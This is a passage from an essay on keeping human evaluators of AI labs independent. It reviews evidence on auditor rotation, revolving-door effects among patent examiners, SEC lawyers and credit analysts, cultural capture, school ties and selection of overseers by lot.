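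Studies of fairly similar questions have reached opposite results in different countries. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh‐look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, contrasts a study of Italy, where only partner changes improved audits, with one of South Africa, where only firm changes had an effect. The South African study measured changes in "key audit matters", the section of a report in which auditors describe their hardest judgments. A new firm may write that section differently without checking the accounts any better.

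A review by the Scottish accountants' institute, ICAS, called the evidence on firm rotation inconclusive. It found some evidence that rotation makes auditors look more independent, but most research did not find that it makes them more independent in fact. In AI oversight, rotation might also reassure the public about an evaluator's friendships even if the evaluations got slightly worse.

The loss of knowledge after a change of firm is the best-supported of the three effects, because earnings, regulators' cautions and inspection findings all point to it. The evidence that a new firm brings a fresh look is patchier, and is strongest where other checks are weak. The effect of expecting a successor is the most promising for AI oversight, since it might improve an evaluation before any knowledge is lost, but the evidence for it comes largely from the Chinese adjustments.

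### Hours, fees and the number of firms

Partner rotation is fairly cheap. Audit hours rise in a new partner's first two years and fall later, while fees drop in the first year and then recover, so the audit firm bears most of the initial cost. The lead partner typically accounts for only about 4.5% of the hours on an audit (293 hours a year for the median client), so most of the people who know the client's systems can stay. The EU requires audit firms to rotate their senior staff one person at a time. A similar rule would suit METR's team of six at Anthropic, though each member presumably does far more than 4.5% of the work.

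At large clients, the incoming lead partner often overlaps with the outgoing one. Gipper and colleagues cite accounts of firms that choose the next partner up to two years ahead, and their data on hours are consistent with the newcomer shadowing the old partner before taking over. Lead partners at these clients show no clear jump in hours in their first year in the role. Shadowing preserves knowledge, but it takes up two senior people's time and gives the newcomer a chance to absorb the old partner's view of the client.

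Clients seem to use a change of partner to bargain for lower fees. The first-year drop in fees was more than twice as large in cities with strong competition among auditors as in less competitive ones, where it was not statistically significant. If labs pay their evaluators, the labs could use each rotation to bargain in the same way. Paying evaluators a fixed fee from a central pool, as in Gujarat, would prevent that.

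Firm rotation is also harder when only a few firms can do the work. Four firms dominate the audits of large companies. If one of them must leave and another does consulting work for the client that the rules forbid its auditor to do, only two of the four remain. That is the minimum number of choices that EU law generally requires the audit committee to offer.

European lawmakers hoped that mandatory rotation would give smaller audit firms a chance to win clients. *EU Statutory Audit Reform* (Willekens, Dekeyser and Simac, 2019) found signs of more competition among the largest auditors after the reform. But clients have mostly moved from one large firm to another. ECMI's *Study on the Audit Directive* found that companies often invited smaller firms to compete, but that these firms were less likely to bid or win the larger and more complex the client was. *A decade of EU audit reform* (Thomadakis,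 2025) reports a significant fall in the number of auditors and audit firms, along with persistent market concentration. Rotation may not have caused the fall, but it has not widened the choice of auditors.

Opinions are mixed on whether the reform made auditors more independent. ECMI concluded that it had. Members of companies' audit committees thought that rotation had improved audits, and auditors agreed to a lesser extent. According to slides published by the World Bank (2024), every group consulted for an EU study was split on independence. Those who saw an increase credited rotation and the restrictions on selling other services to audit clients.

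A newer study of accounting data is also hard to interpret. EUTRUST's *Did EU Audit Reform Deliver?* summarizes work by Mnif and Bouassida (2026), who compared European listed companies before and after the reform. Discretionary accruals fell, which suggests better audits. But accruals were also lower where auditors had been with their clients longer, so rotation is unlikely to have caused the improvement. The reform also limited auditors' other services and strengthened audit committees, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes in those years.

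AI labs would have even less choice of evaluator than Big Four clients have of auditor. A rule that barred METR from a lab for four years might leave nobody with comparable experience to replace it. Rotating individual evaluators would require fewer qualified organizations, but those organizations would still depend just as much on labs for access.

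## Employment records and the revolving door

An overseer whose appointment ends has to find a new job, unlike an audit partner, who keeps a job at the audit firm after rotating off a client. The companies with the most use for an overseer's skills are often the ones the overseer has been judging. Researchers can use employment records to see where overseers went next and check whether those overseers had favored the people who later hired them.

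### Two predictions

Economists have predicted both that overseers will go easy on companies that might hire them and, as Che argued, that they will work harder to show their skill. Which happens depends in large part on what the employer wants. A law firm that hires former officials for their friendly contacts at the agency gives officials a reason to be lenient, while a firm that hires them because they know how the agency wins its cases gives them a reason to win cases.

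Investors seem to think that hiring former regulators benefits a firm, whatever the reason. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) reports that a US financial firm's shares gained an average of 0.6% relative to its industry on the day it announced such a hire.

A match between lenient decisions and later jobs proves little by itself. Suppose a patent examiner approves most of a law firm's applications and then goes to work there. The examiner may have been lenient to improve their chances of being hired. But the firm may also write unusually good applications, or the examiner may have joined because they came to admire its work. A convincing study has to rule out these innocent explanations.

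### Patent examiners

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) comes closest to doing so. It matches 1,023,669 US patent applications with the examiners who decided them and those examiners' later careers. Law firms file most applications for inventors, and they like to hire former examiners. The patent office sorts applications by technology and distributes them more or less at random within small specialist units, so an examiner can't pick the easy cases from a favorite firm. Supervisors must approve junior examiners' decisions, but they are busy and usually do so with little scrutiny.

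Patent examiners who later joined a law firm had approved its applications at a rate 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher than other firms' applications, a relative increase of roughly 13–18%. The 8.5-point estimate comes from the strictest comparison, which controls for each examiner's overall leniency and each firm's overall success.

Further tests make an innocent explanation less likely. First, examiners were also more lenient toward firms that might have hired them but did not. Grant rates were about 5 points higher for other firms in the eventual employer's ZIP code. Second, favoritism toward the future employer averaged 16 points in years of strong private-sector job growth and 7.4 points in weak years, a difference that admiration for the firm's work would not explain.

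The third test uses the examiners' colleges, which they had chosen before they decided any patent applications. Examiners who later left for law firms tended to find jobs near their colleges, and while still in office they granted more patents to firms there. Examiners who stayed at the patent office did not grant more patents to firms near their colleges.

The favored patents were also worse by a common, if rough, measure of quality. They received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents than other patents did. Overall, though, the patents these examiners granted received about 6–9% more citations than those their colleagues granted. So these may have been good examiners whose standards slipped when a possible employer was involved.

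As in the model by De Chiara and Schwarz, this leniency requires no secret agreement, so protecting whistleblowers would do little to stop it. An examiner may just want to avoid annoying a possible future employer.

### Lawyers at the securities regulator

The best-known evidence for the opposite prediction concerns trial lawyers at the SEC. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (2014; final version 2015), deHaan, Koh and colleagues traced 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, 31% had left for private law firms and 58% were still at the SEC.

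The researchers measured toughness in three ways: the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally. Lawyers who left for any law firm had won higher damages than their colleagues in cases that included damages, but were otherwise much like them.

The difference was clearer among lawyers who joined firms that specialize in defending clients against the SEC. For each additional case in the sample that the new employer had defended, damages in the lawyer's SEC cases had been 28% higher. Criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely and charges against the chief executive 7.4% more likely. These firms evidently wanted to hire lawyers who had been tough opponents.

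Perhaps the most able lawyers win bigger cases and also get the best jobs, and the prospect of a job did not make anyone try harder. deHaan and colleagues controlled for education and experience, but those are weak measures of ability. They also argue that which explanation is right may not matter for policy, since the SEC gets tougher enforcement either way. But it does affect what harm a job ban would do. If the prospect of a job motivates effort, a ban would make the existing staff work less hard. If not, the main danger is that able lawyers would never apply.

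Some evidence also suggested favoritism. Lawyers bound for specialist firms got weaker results on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or if the new firm already employed many SEC alumni. Contacts are presumably worth more in both situations.

The most serious limitation is that the SEC does not publish the investigations it drops. A lawyer could fight hard in the cases that reach court and still have helped a future employer's client by dropping an investigation. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of this in cases with heavy media coverage, where dropping the charges would be harder, and found nothing suspicious. Michael Smallberg, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, told The New York Times that he did not dispute their findings but doubted that one study could cover every way the revolving door might affect the SEC.

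### Credit analysts and bank regulators

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Their analysts are private overseers and often leave to work for companies or banks whose debt they have rated.

*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. It found that analysts who went to work for a firm they rated had inflated that firm's ratings before the move, but not those of the other firms they rated. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation. According to deHaan and colleagues, an earlier version of the study found that these analysts had tended to be tough raters until their last year at the agency.

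*The job rating game* (Kempf, 2020) studies ratings of securitized finance, in which banks bundle loans and sell them to investors. Investment banks more often hired analysts whose ratings had been accurate, which fits the idea that employers want skill. On average, analysts who left were no worse at rating their future employers' securities than at rating others. But ProMarket, an economics publication, reports that in an analyst's last year at the rating agency Moody's, ratings of the future employer's securities began to become less accurate.

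The evidence on bank regulators is less direct. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) summarize a 2014 study by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, who followed regulators' careers and found that more people moved between the public and private sectors when enforcement was intense. If banks mainly rewarded leniency, one might expect the reverse. Regulators may learn more in busy periods and so become more valuable to employers. However, banks under pressure would also want more help from former regulators, regardless of how they had behaved in office. The study compares periods and places, so it can't show how an individual examiner treated the bank that later hired them.

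### Why the results conflict

| Overseers | Work in general | Treatment of the future employer |
|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners (Tabakovic and Wollmann) | Patents cited 6–9% more than colleagues' | 8.5–11.9 points more grants; 21–27% fewer citations |
| SEC trial lawyers (deHaan and colleagues) | Tougher results among those who joined specialist defense firms | Not measured directly |
| Corporate credit analysts (Cornaggia and colleagues) | No inflated ratings for other firms | Ratings inflated by about 0.1 standard deviations |
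| Securitized-finance analysts (Kempf) | Banks more often hired accurate analysts | No difference on average; accuracy fell in the last year |
| Bank regulators (Lucca and colleagues) | More job moves when enforcement was intense | Not measured |

The findings are more compatible than they first appear. People who leave for industry often seem to be at least as good at their work as those who stay, and their leniency is mostly limited to decisions about a possible employer. Research that measures only the overall quality of their work will therefore make the revolving door look harmless or even useful. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) similarly concludes that whether the revolving door is good or bad can depend on the agency.

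The type of decision probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. Patent examiners decide cases filed by firms that might hire them, with little supervision, and few outsiders will notice that one patent was too generous. An SEC trial lawyer's results, by contrast, are public, and opposing defense firms can see how good the lawyer is. Beating those firms may improve the lawyer's chances of a job with them, even though it hurts their client. Credit ratings are in between, since a bad one may come to light when the borrower defaults, but possibly years after the analyst has left.

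This is my reading of five studies that also differ in period, profession and method. None of them varied the visibility of a decision while keeping everything else the same.

### What happens when the law restricts later jobs

Most American states limit the work officials may do after leaving office. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long 2012) compared electricity prices from 1960 to 1996 in states that had adopted such laws and states that had not yet adopted them. State commissioners set these prices, so if the hope of a job with a power company led commissioners to allow it higher prices, the laws should lower prices.

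Prices for industrial customers fell by about 5–9% in the first four years, but the difference then disappeared. Prices for households and shops did not change significantly. Law and Long suggest that the companies eventually had to raise prices to cover rising costs, and that they may have found other ways to influence commissioners, such as campaign contributions. Prices also reflect commissioners' conduct only indirectly, so a real change in their behavior could easily go undetected.

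The effect of the federal government's one-year restriction on senior staff can be tested more precisely because the restriction depends on salary. In 2021, it applied to employees whose basic pay was at least $172,400. For a year after leaving, they may not contact their old agency about official business on anyone else's behalf, or represent or advise foreign entities. They may still take a job in the industry and give advice behind the scenes.

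Kalmenovitz and colleagues examined nearly 22 million annual payroll records from 2004 to 2021. For each agency, they estimated how many people would normally earn each salary and looked for an unexplained cluster just below the threshold. They found one at 33 agencies, where they estimate that 49% of staff respond to the rule, giving up about 7.4% of their potential pay to stay below the threshold. The SEC was exempt until 2014, and its cluster appeared only after the exemption ended.

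The people in these clusters had earned more promotions and bonuses than their peers but accepted fewer promotions as they neared the threshold. They were also more likely to leave the government, and those who left were more than twice as likely as average to become lobbyists. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* finds that congressional staff similarly keep their pay just below the level that triggers their own one-year restriction. If an AI oversight body tied a cooling-off period to salary or rank, some of its best evaluators would probably turn down promotions.

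Kalmenovitz and colleagues also used the end of the SEC's exemption to test whether the restriction changed enforcement. Among 609 attorneys between 2010 and 2017, they compared those with salaries up to $5,000 above the threshold with those up to $5,000 below it. After 2014, attorneys above the threshold, whose outside prospects had become less valuable, increased their enforcement activity relative to those below.

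This is close to the opposite of what deHaan and colleagues found at the same agency. The results may differ because they measured how hard lawyers pushed once the SEC had filed a case, while Kalmenovitz and colleagues measured how much enforcement the attorneys did. A lawyer who hoped to join a defense firm might bring fewer cases but fight those hard.

The newer result has its own weakness, which is possible selection bias. After the exemption ended, 94% of the attorneys in the sample were just below the threshold, up from 64% before. The few still above it may already have cared less about leaving and more about enforcement, which would produce part of the same pattern even if the restriction didn't change anyone's behavior.

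Either way, the estimated effects on the government as a whole are small. Kalmenovitz and colleagues built a model from their results to predict what other rules would do:

| Change to the one-year restriction | Leniency | Supply of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Extend it to two years | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| Abolish it | +1.7% | +0.2% |

They think the effects are small because employees can stay below the threshold, and suggest that stronger internal supervision might achieve more. A rule that covered everyone would be harder to avoid, but would probably also make recruitment more difficult.

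### Who takes the job

Restrictions can change who becomes an overseer as well as how overseers behave. Law and Long collected information on 97 utility commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Where the law barred commissioners from later working on cases they had handled, they served about 3.2 fewer years (the sample average was 6.6) and were about 40 percentage points less likely to take a private-sector job. The sample is small, and states with strict laws may differ in other ways.

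Commissioners plausibly leave sooner under these laws because they can't later work on cases they handled in office, so each additional year rules out more future work. A related paper, *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011), found that commissioners in states with these laws also had less expertise.

State legislatures provide a larger test of the effect on applicants. In *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026) used differences in when states adopted their laws, and found that fewer new candidates ran for office after a law was in place. The Cato Institute notes in a summary of the research that such laws may also encourage sitting members to stay, because they can no longer profit immediately from leaving. That is the reverse of what happened among utility commissioners, possibly because a legislator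 doesn't pick up a new conflict with every case.

Better pay is the obvious alternative to a restriction, but the form of the pay matters. *Escaping Pay-for-Performance* (Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz, 2025) studied 30,000 US financial regulators as their agencies introduced performance pay. The regulators put more effort into writing rules, but voluntary departures rose by 40–54%, and those who left earned starting salaries 38% higher in the private sector. People with good outside options and a weaker commitment to public service were the most likely to leave. Bonuses for AI evaluators might therefore improve evaluations but also make it easier for labs to hire the evaluators away.

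### Short terms and the job market

Most of the SEC lawyers in the sample stayed at the agency, so many of them may never have seriously considered working for a defense law firm. But officials serving a short, nonrenewable term all have a reason to think about their next employer.

The rating studies suggest that the final year is the most dangerous, and shorter terms put more of the staff in their final year. If a body has six evaluators on staggered six-year terms, one of them is in the last year at any time. With two-year terms, three are. A term limit meant to prevent friendships could therefore increase the influence of future job prospects.

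That is an inference, because none of these studies compares overseers on short terms with overseers who could stay. It may also overstate the danger. The patent examiners and analysts chose to leave, and some had probably wanted an industry job for years. Term limits would also apply to many people who would rather stay in public service or who plan to return to a university. A two-year evaluator also has less time to build a relationship with any one lab. And if employers look for skill, as the specialist defense firms did, evaluators might do their best work in their final year. Still, the patent results show that examiners are more lenient when jobs are plentiful, and a fixed end date gives every overseer a reason to pay attention to the job market.

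A cooling-off period could weaken the pull of lab jobs, but it is a heavier burden when terms are short. A one-year ban on working for a lab amounts to about six weeks of waiting per year served after an eight-year term, and six months per year served after a two-year term. Unless somebody pays evaluators during the wait, a short term followed by a long ban will mostly attract people who don't need the money or don't want to work at a lab. Some of the latter would make excellent evaluators, but there may not be enough of them.

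The federal restriction would be a poor model in any case. It limits contact with the former agency, and that contact matters a great deal to a lobbyist. But a lab that hires a red-teamer to improve its safeguards loses almost nothing if that person can't contact former colleagues for a year. To have much effect on AI evaluators, a ban would have to cover taking the job itself.

Rotation complicates such a ban further. Suppose an evaluator spends a year each on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in that order, then leaves. If a two-year ban runs from the evaluator's last work on each company, the evaluator can join Anthropic immediately. If it runs from the day of departure, the evaluator can't join any of the three for two years and has few comparable employers left.

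An independent career path would avoid this problem by giving evaluators somewhere else to go. SEC lawyers have one in principle. Platt (2021) describes the law firms that sue companies on behalf of investors as the other "door" for SEC attorneys. Those firms have a reason to value a lawyer who was hard on companies. But ProMarket notes that SEC attorneys deal constantly with defense lawyers and hardly ever with investors' lawyers, so they tend to absorb the defense side's view of investors' suits. Few overseers will choose a second career path if they seldom meet anyone who has taken it.

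### Fewer employers in AI

Patent examiners could choose among many law firms. The firm that hired the most examiners in the data took 48, and other examiners went to offices all over the country. An AI evaluator who wants to keep doing highly technical work for high pay has only a few labs to choose from, and those are also the main companies to evaluate, so nearly every evaluation is of a possible employer.

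If AI evaluators behave like patent examiners, they would tend to be lenient toward all the labs, and this would be hard to detect. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare how an examiner treated a future employer with how the same examiner treated firms where he or she was unlikely to work. There may be no such firms for AI evaluators, so someone who was equally lenient with every lab would look consistent.

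The pay gap between a government AI institute and a leading lab is probably also larger than the gap in patent work. At 2024 rates, a patent examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney could make as much as $160,000. A larger gap would make industry jobs more tempting and a job ban more costly.

These comparisons favor rotating evaluators between labs while letting them keep their jobs, as audit partners do. Rotation would end an evaluator's contact with a particular company without forcing them to seek work from any company. Evaluators could still leave, as many patent examiners did even though they could have stayed. But those with a secure post and good prospects within the oversight body could displease the labs with less risk to their careers.

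## Studies of friendship, identity and outside community ties

A secure job protects an evaluator's income, but the evaluator may still like the people at a lab, want their respect and come to share their view of AI risk. Outside embedding (having friends and standing outside the industry) is meant to counter this kind of cultural capture.

*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) explains cultural capture through identity, status and relationships. Regulators are more likely to accept an argument from someone they see as part of their own group, look up to or know socially. Any of these can tip a decision when the merits are unclear.

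### Identity, status and relationships

People favor their own group even when chance created it. In one experiment that Kwak cites, Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than members of other platoons. Bank regulators had stronger reasons to identify with bankers, since many people held both jobs during their careers. When staff setting up a new US consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution in 2010, a bank regulator told an executive there, "No, I'm one of you," after the executive mistook the regulator for one of the visitors.

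Status can influence people even when it is irrelevant. In one bargaining game, researchers called some players "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz results but in effect at random, and other players offered the stars more money. Before the 2008 crisis, finance had wealth, glamour and the support of Nobel laureates. Regulators who couldn't follow the math behind a new risk model had to choose between an old rule known to be crude and a new one that famous economists supported.

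Personal contact can build sympathy even when nothing of value changes hands. The blogger Steve Randy Waldman met senior officials at the US Treasury in 2009, received only cookies, and wrote afterwards, "I have been corrupted, a little." Industry has more opportunities than anyone else to build such sympathy. In early 2011, the chair of the US derivatives regulator estimated that over 90% of his agency's 475 recent meetings had been with large institutions or corporations.

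Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where overseers resemble the people they oversee and know many of them, where the industry has high status and an appealing social purpose, and where the issues are highly technical. AI evaluation meets all these conditions. Kwak also thinks cultural capture may be harder to reverse than bribery, because a bribed official would switch sides for a better offer, while people who have absorbed a group's beliefs may not know where those beliefs came from.

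Cultural capture is also very hard to prove. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that regulatory decisions always have more than one possible cause. Researchers have had more success with narrower questions, such as whether auditors are more lenient toward people from their old university.

### Rotation within one social world

Moving an evaluator from one lab to another ends daily contact with the first lab's staff but leaves many other social influences in place. Evaluators who identify with AI researchers in general will keep doing so, and the field's most admired people have the same status at every lab. Evaluators can also have friends at several labs. If an evaluator has twelve friends spread evenly across four labs, every rotation among those labs leads to one where three of them work.

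According to one employee of their agency, nearly all the inspectors of offshore oil platforms in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and some had been friends with people there "all their life." Sending such an inspector to another company's platform would probably change little.

Rotation also depends on attachment forming slowly. Bauer (2015), in *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience*, argues that auditors can quickly identify with a client. He ran two experiments in which auditors had no history with the client. Those who identified more strongly with it, because they shared its values, agreed more with its preferred accounting treatment. If evaluators also identify with a lab because they share its values, they may be biased from the first day, and a replacement with the same values would be biased too.

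### Auditors and clients from the same university

School ties are convenient to study because people form them long before an audit and records show who attended which university. Guan, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes?*, collected such records by hand in China. Auditors who had attended the same university as a client's executives were more likely to issue favorable opinions, especially when the client was in financial distress. Their clients had higher discretionary accruals and were more likely to later correct their earnings downward. These auditors also earned higher fees.

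*Do social ties between external auditors and audit committee members*, by He, Pittman and colleagues, examines auditors' ties to the board members who are supposed to oversee the audit. Auditors with a school tie were about 33% less likely to issue a modified opinion, which warns readers of a problem with the accounts. The companies were also more likely to correct their accounts later or be sanctioned for irregularities. The effect was generally concentrated in closer ties, such as when both people had graduated from the same department. *The Social Ties Factor on Audit Quality*, by Sieh and Huang, reports that the sample covered companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen between 2004 and 2010, and that better corporate governance reduced the harm.

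According to CUHK Business School's *Guanxi and Auditing*, school ties also did less damage when the audit firm was large or far from the client. Large firms presumably have more reputation to lose, and distant auditors have fewer chances to bond with executives.

These studies did not assign auditors at random. A company with something to hide may look for a friendly auditor, in which case the tie is partly a result of bad accounts. A shared university is also a crude measure of friendship, because two graduates may never have met. That would tend to make the measured effect smaller than that of a real friendship.

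In South Korea, by contrast, Kwon and Yi's *Do Social Ties between CEOs and Engagement Audit Partners Affect Audit Quality* (2018) found that audits were better and fees higher when the chief executive and the audit partner had school ties, with no sign of reduced effort. Investors have little legal protection in South Korea too, so weak law alone can't explain the harm in China. Wong and others also found better audits, at lower cost, where a former partner of the audit firm sat on the client's audit committee.

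Ties can help, probably because they carry information. He and colleagues note that a friendly committee member may tell the auditor more, or support the auditor in a dispute with management. Similarly, an engineer at a lab may mention a worrying test result to a trusted evaluator but not to a stranger. The studies disagree on whether this benefit outweighs the bias, and the answer for AI evaluators may differ from both the Chinese and the Korean findings.

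### Feeling part of the industry

Researchers have used surveys to try to measure attachment more directly. *Linking skeptical judgment with skeptical action* summarizes one such study, *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity* (Bamber and Iyer, 2007), which found that auditors who identified more with a client were more inclined to give in to its position.

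Surveys in Sweden have found similar results. In *Auditors' identification with their clients*, Svanberg and Öhman (2015) surveyed 141 auditors outside the four largest firms. Those who identified more with a client were more likely to give in to it and to report other lapses in quality. In *Client-identified auditor's initial negotiation tactics*, 152 experienced audit partners imagined a negotiation with their largest client. The more they identified with the client, the more likely they were to concede or compromise. Neidermeyer and others (2017) surveyed 198 auditors and found that they were less objective when the client had inspiring leaders. Identification with the client explained only part of this effect, so a charismatic lab founder might influence even evaluators who don't identify with the lab.

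In *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, Herda and Lavelle found that identifying with a client and being committed to it had opposite effects on objectivity. An evaluator may therefore be able to want a lab to succeed without going easy on it, as long as the evaluator doesn't feel that the lab's reputation is their own.

*I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head* (Veltrop and de Haan, 2014) is the survey closest to public oversight. It asked 254 supervisors at the Dutch central bank and the Dutch markets authority how far they agreed with statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult." About half of Dutch financial supervisors had come from the industry. Respondents who had worked longer in finance identified with it more.

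Supervisors who identified with the industry also reported doing their jobs less well, but only if they had a weak professional identity as supervisors. Based on the study's coefficients, among supervisors one standard deviation below average in professional identity, each additional standard deviation of identification with finance went with reported performance roughly 0.37 standard deviations lower. Among those one standard deviation above average, the difference was close to zero.

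The study's measure of performance is weak. Supervisors estimated how their boss would rate them on tasks such as completing assigned duties, and their average answer was 6.06 out of 7. A supervisor could complete every duty on time and still be too lenient with banks. The simple correlation between identification and performance was only −0.05, and the larger negative effect came from a model that included professional identity.

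Veltrop and de Haan argue that their results don't support rotation or cooling-off periods, because identification with finance persists after people leave the industry and doesn't depend on how long they have been supervisors. But in their regression, longer-serving supervisors identified more with the industry. The coefficient was 0.14 for time as a supervisor, compared with 0.18 for earlier years in finance. Longer-serving supervisors also had a stronger professional identity. Each person was surveyed only once, and the study did not compare people who rotated with people who stayed, so it provides little evidence for or against rotation.

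Bauer provides better evidence that professional identity can protect judgment, because he manipulated it in an experiment. When he made auditors more aware of their professional identity, those who identified with the client no longer agreed with the client more than other auditors did. He suggests doing this as a cheaper alternative to rotation.

Bauer's earlier doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, however, shows that this protection has limits. Auditors with a strong professional identity agreed with the client no less than others did, even after he had made that identity salient. An oversight body could easily begin each evaluation by reminding evaluators whom they serve, but a reminder that works once in an experiment may lose its effect when repeated over many reports.

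### Another source of status

A profession can reward evaluators as well as remind them of their duties. If their peers admire findings that are critical of a lab, and promotions and prizes depend on those peers, losing the lab's approval matters less. Veltrop and de Haan recommend courses and a professional group for supervisors. The AI Evaluator Forum might grow into such a group, though its members still rely on the labs for access. In the Dutch data, supervisors who identified strongly with their profession also tended to identify strongly with finance (a correlation of 0.40). A stronger profession may therefore help evaluators resist a lab's views without making them feel less close to it.

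In 1991, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a more adversarial arrangement called tripartism. As Kwak describes it, a nongovernmental organization gets full access to the regulatory process and the right to take legal action over violations. Competition between such organizations is supposed to stop the company from capturing the organization as well. In AI oversight, a consumer or civil liberties group might attend when a government institute discusses its findings with a lab, see the same evidence, and go to court if the institute ignored a breach.

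The group would need a legal right to see evidence that labs now redact, and the money and patience to keep attending meetings. A coalition of hundreds of progressive organizations took part when the US Congress debated financial reform in 2009 and 2010, but once the work moved to the agencies, industry representatives were much better able to keep going to the meetings.

Kwak proposes that an official public advocate could represent consumers before an agency, as similar programs do in insurance regulation, and that independent devil's advocates inside an agency could argue against its preferred view. He gives no measurements of either proposal's effect on capture. The devil's advocate idea has some indirect experimental support, because plaintiffs and defendants who had to list the weaknesses of their own cases lost their self-serving bias. An evaluation team could similarly be required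 to write the best case against releasing a model before it signs off.

The sociologist Peter Evans used the term "embedded autonomy" for a combination of closeness and independence. In his account of industrial development in countries such as South Korea, effective agencies had dense ties to companies, but their officials won their posts on merit, expected long careers and were loyal to the agency. The ties gave officials information, while their careers protected their judgment. This resembles the case for putting evaluators inside labs while giving them secure jobs elsewhere, and is consistent with the Dutch finding on professional identity. But Evans studied governments that wanted their companies to grow, so his cases do not show that the same arrangement would produce inspectors willing to stop a company from releasing a product.

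### The costs of outside embedding

An outside community can bias an overseer too. Critics have accused the US Environmental Protection Agency of being too close to environmental groups, though other scholars reject the charge. Such closeness would not strictly be capture, because the agency doesn't oversee those groups. But the public could still lose if an AI evaluator exaggerated a danger to please friends and a useful model stayed off the market as a result.

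Independent standing may also achieve little if decision-makers are free to ignore the person who has it. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, a leading finance scholar, warned at the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalization was making the system less stable. A vice chair of the Fed and a former Treasury secretary criticized him strongly, and policy did not change. Rajan's position outside the Fed may have helped him speak up, but it gave him no power over its decisions.

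One objection to policing friendships is that it is intrusive. Kwak doubts that dealings between regulators and companies could or should be made impersonal. A ban on friendships would also encourage people to hide them. Nuclear regulators do, however, set conduct rules for inspectors stationed at plants.

He and colleagues suggest the milder step of disclosing informal ties and moving auditors who have them to other clients. Before assigning staff to evaluate a lab, an AI oversight body could ask them to confidentially declare any partners, housemates and close friends who work there. METR's public statement about its staff's social ties is too general for this purpose. In a field this small, the body might sometimes run out of qualified people without such ties. It could then let a conflicted expert answer questions but leave the conclusions to a colleague.

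### The AI safety community

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, donors and organizations worried that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Its members work for evaluators, the government institutes and the labs, so it is unclear whether it counts as an outside community.

The argument for treating this community as a safeguard is that its members chose this work because they fear the technology. Kwak makes a similar point about the Environmental Protection Agency, whose recruits probably arrive with strong views about environmental protection and expect themselves to act on them. An evaluator who believes that a model could help kill millions of people has a strong reason to report a flaw. METR's willingness to criticize Anthropic's risk reports is consistent with this. Lab employees who share the concern may also be more open with evaluators, as in the optimistic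 account of school ties.

Concern about catastrophe also gives evaluators a reason to identify with some labs. Some AI evaluators may think that a safety-minded lab is a force for good, and former colleagues in senior jobs there can tell them so. An environmental inspector, by contrast, is unlikely to think that an oil company exists to prevent pollution. An appealing social purpose is one of Kwak's conditions for cultural capture. An evaluator who sincerely wants to prevent a catastrophe could therefore hesitate to damage the lab that seems most careful.

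If this happens, the bias will probably affect some kinds of findings more than others. Evaluators in the community would have little reason to hide a technical flaw, since fixing it serves the cause. They might be more lenient when judging whether a trusted lab should train its next model, whether to believe its leaders' assurances, or whether its good intentions excuse a weak argument. They might also be too harsh on a lab that the community dislikes.

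A fairly cheap experiment could test for this. Researchers could give the same invented risk report to a few hundred people who work on AI safety, tell a random half that it came from a lab the community trusts and the rest that it came from one the community distrusts, and compare their verdicts. Repeating the experiment with computer security experts or statisticians would show whether outsiders are less easily swayed by the name. Unlike an experiment on real evaluations, it would not need many labs. But it would measure quick judgments by people with nothing at stake, and friendships might matter more in real evaluations.

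Recruiting evaluators from fields such as computer security, medicine or aviation safety would bring in people whose reputations depend less on the labs. They would need time to learn how the models work, and some might already believe that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated, which could suit the labs. A team that mixes these recruits with AI specialists looks safer than one made up of either group alone, provided its members can publish their disagreements. Geographic distance may also help, if the Chinese result on auditors carries over. An evaluator in London is less likely than one in Berkeley to share a house with Anthropic's staff, but would be close to Google DeepMind's headquarters.

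## Jury research and selection of overseers by lot

Recruits from medicine or computer security have fewer ties to the labs than AI specialists do, but somebody still has to choose them, and some will later want a job at a lab. With selection by lot, nobody chooses the overseers or knows in advance who they will be, so a company can't court them beforehand. A person who serves for two weeks and then returns to an ordinary job also has no career in oversight to protect.

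The courts of ancient Athens relied heavily on selection by lot. The city kept a list of about 6,000 jurors. A treatise from Aristotle's school describes how officials drew lots on the morning of a hearing, both to pick that day's jurors and to assign them to courts. Juries usually had several hundred members, so a litigant who wanted to bribe one had to pay a great many people within a few hours. The precaution had a reason, since the same treatise names the politician Anytus as the first Athenian to bribe a jury.

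### Bagg's citizen oversight juries

In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, Samuel Bagg (2022) argues that people chosen by lottery are better suited to detecting capture than to making laws. Powerful interests can influence who gets appointed to an ordinary oversight body and can tempt its members with later jobs. Career officials also share blind spots, which Bagg links to cultural capture. People drawn at random from the whole population are hard to capture in any of these ways.

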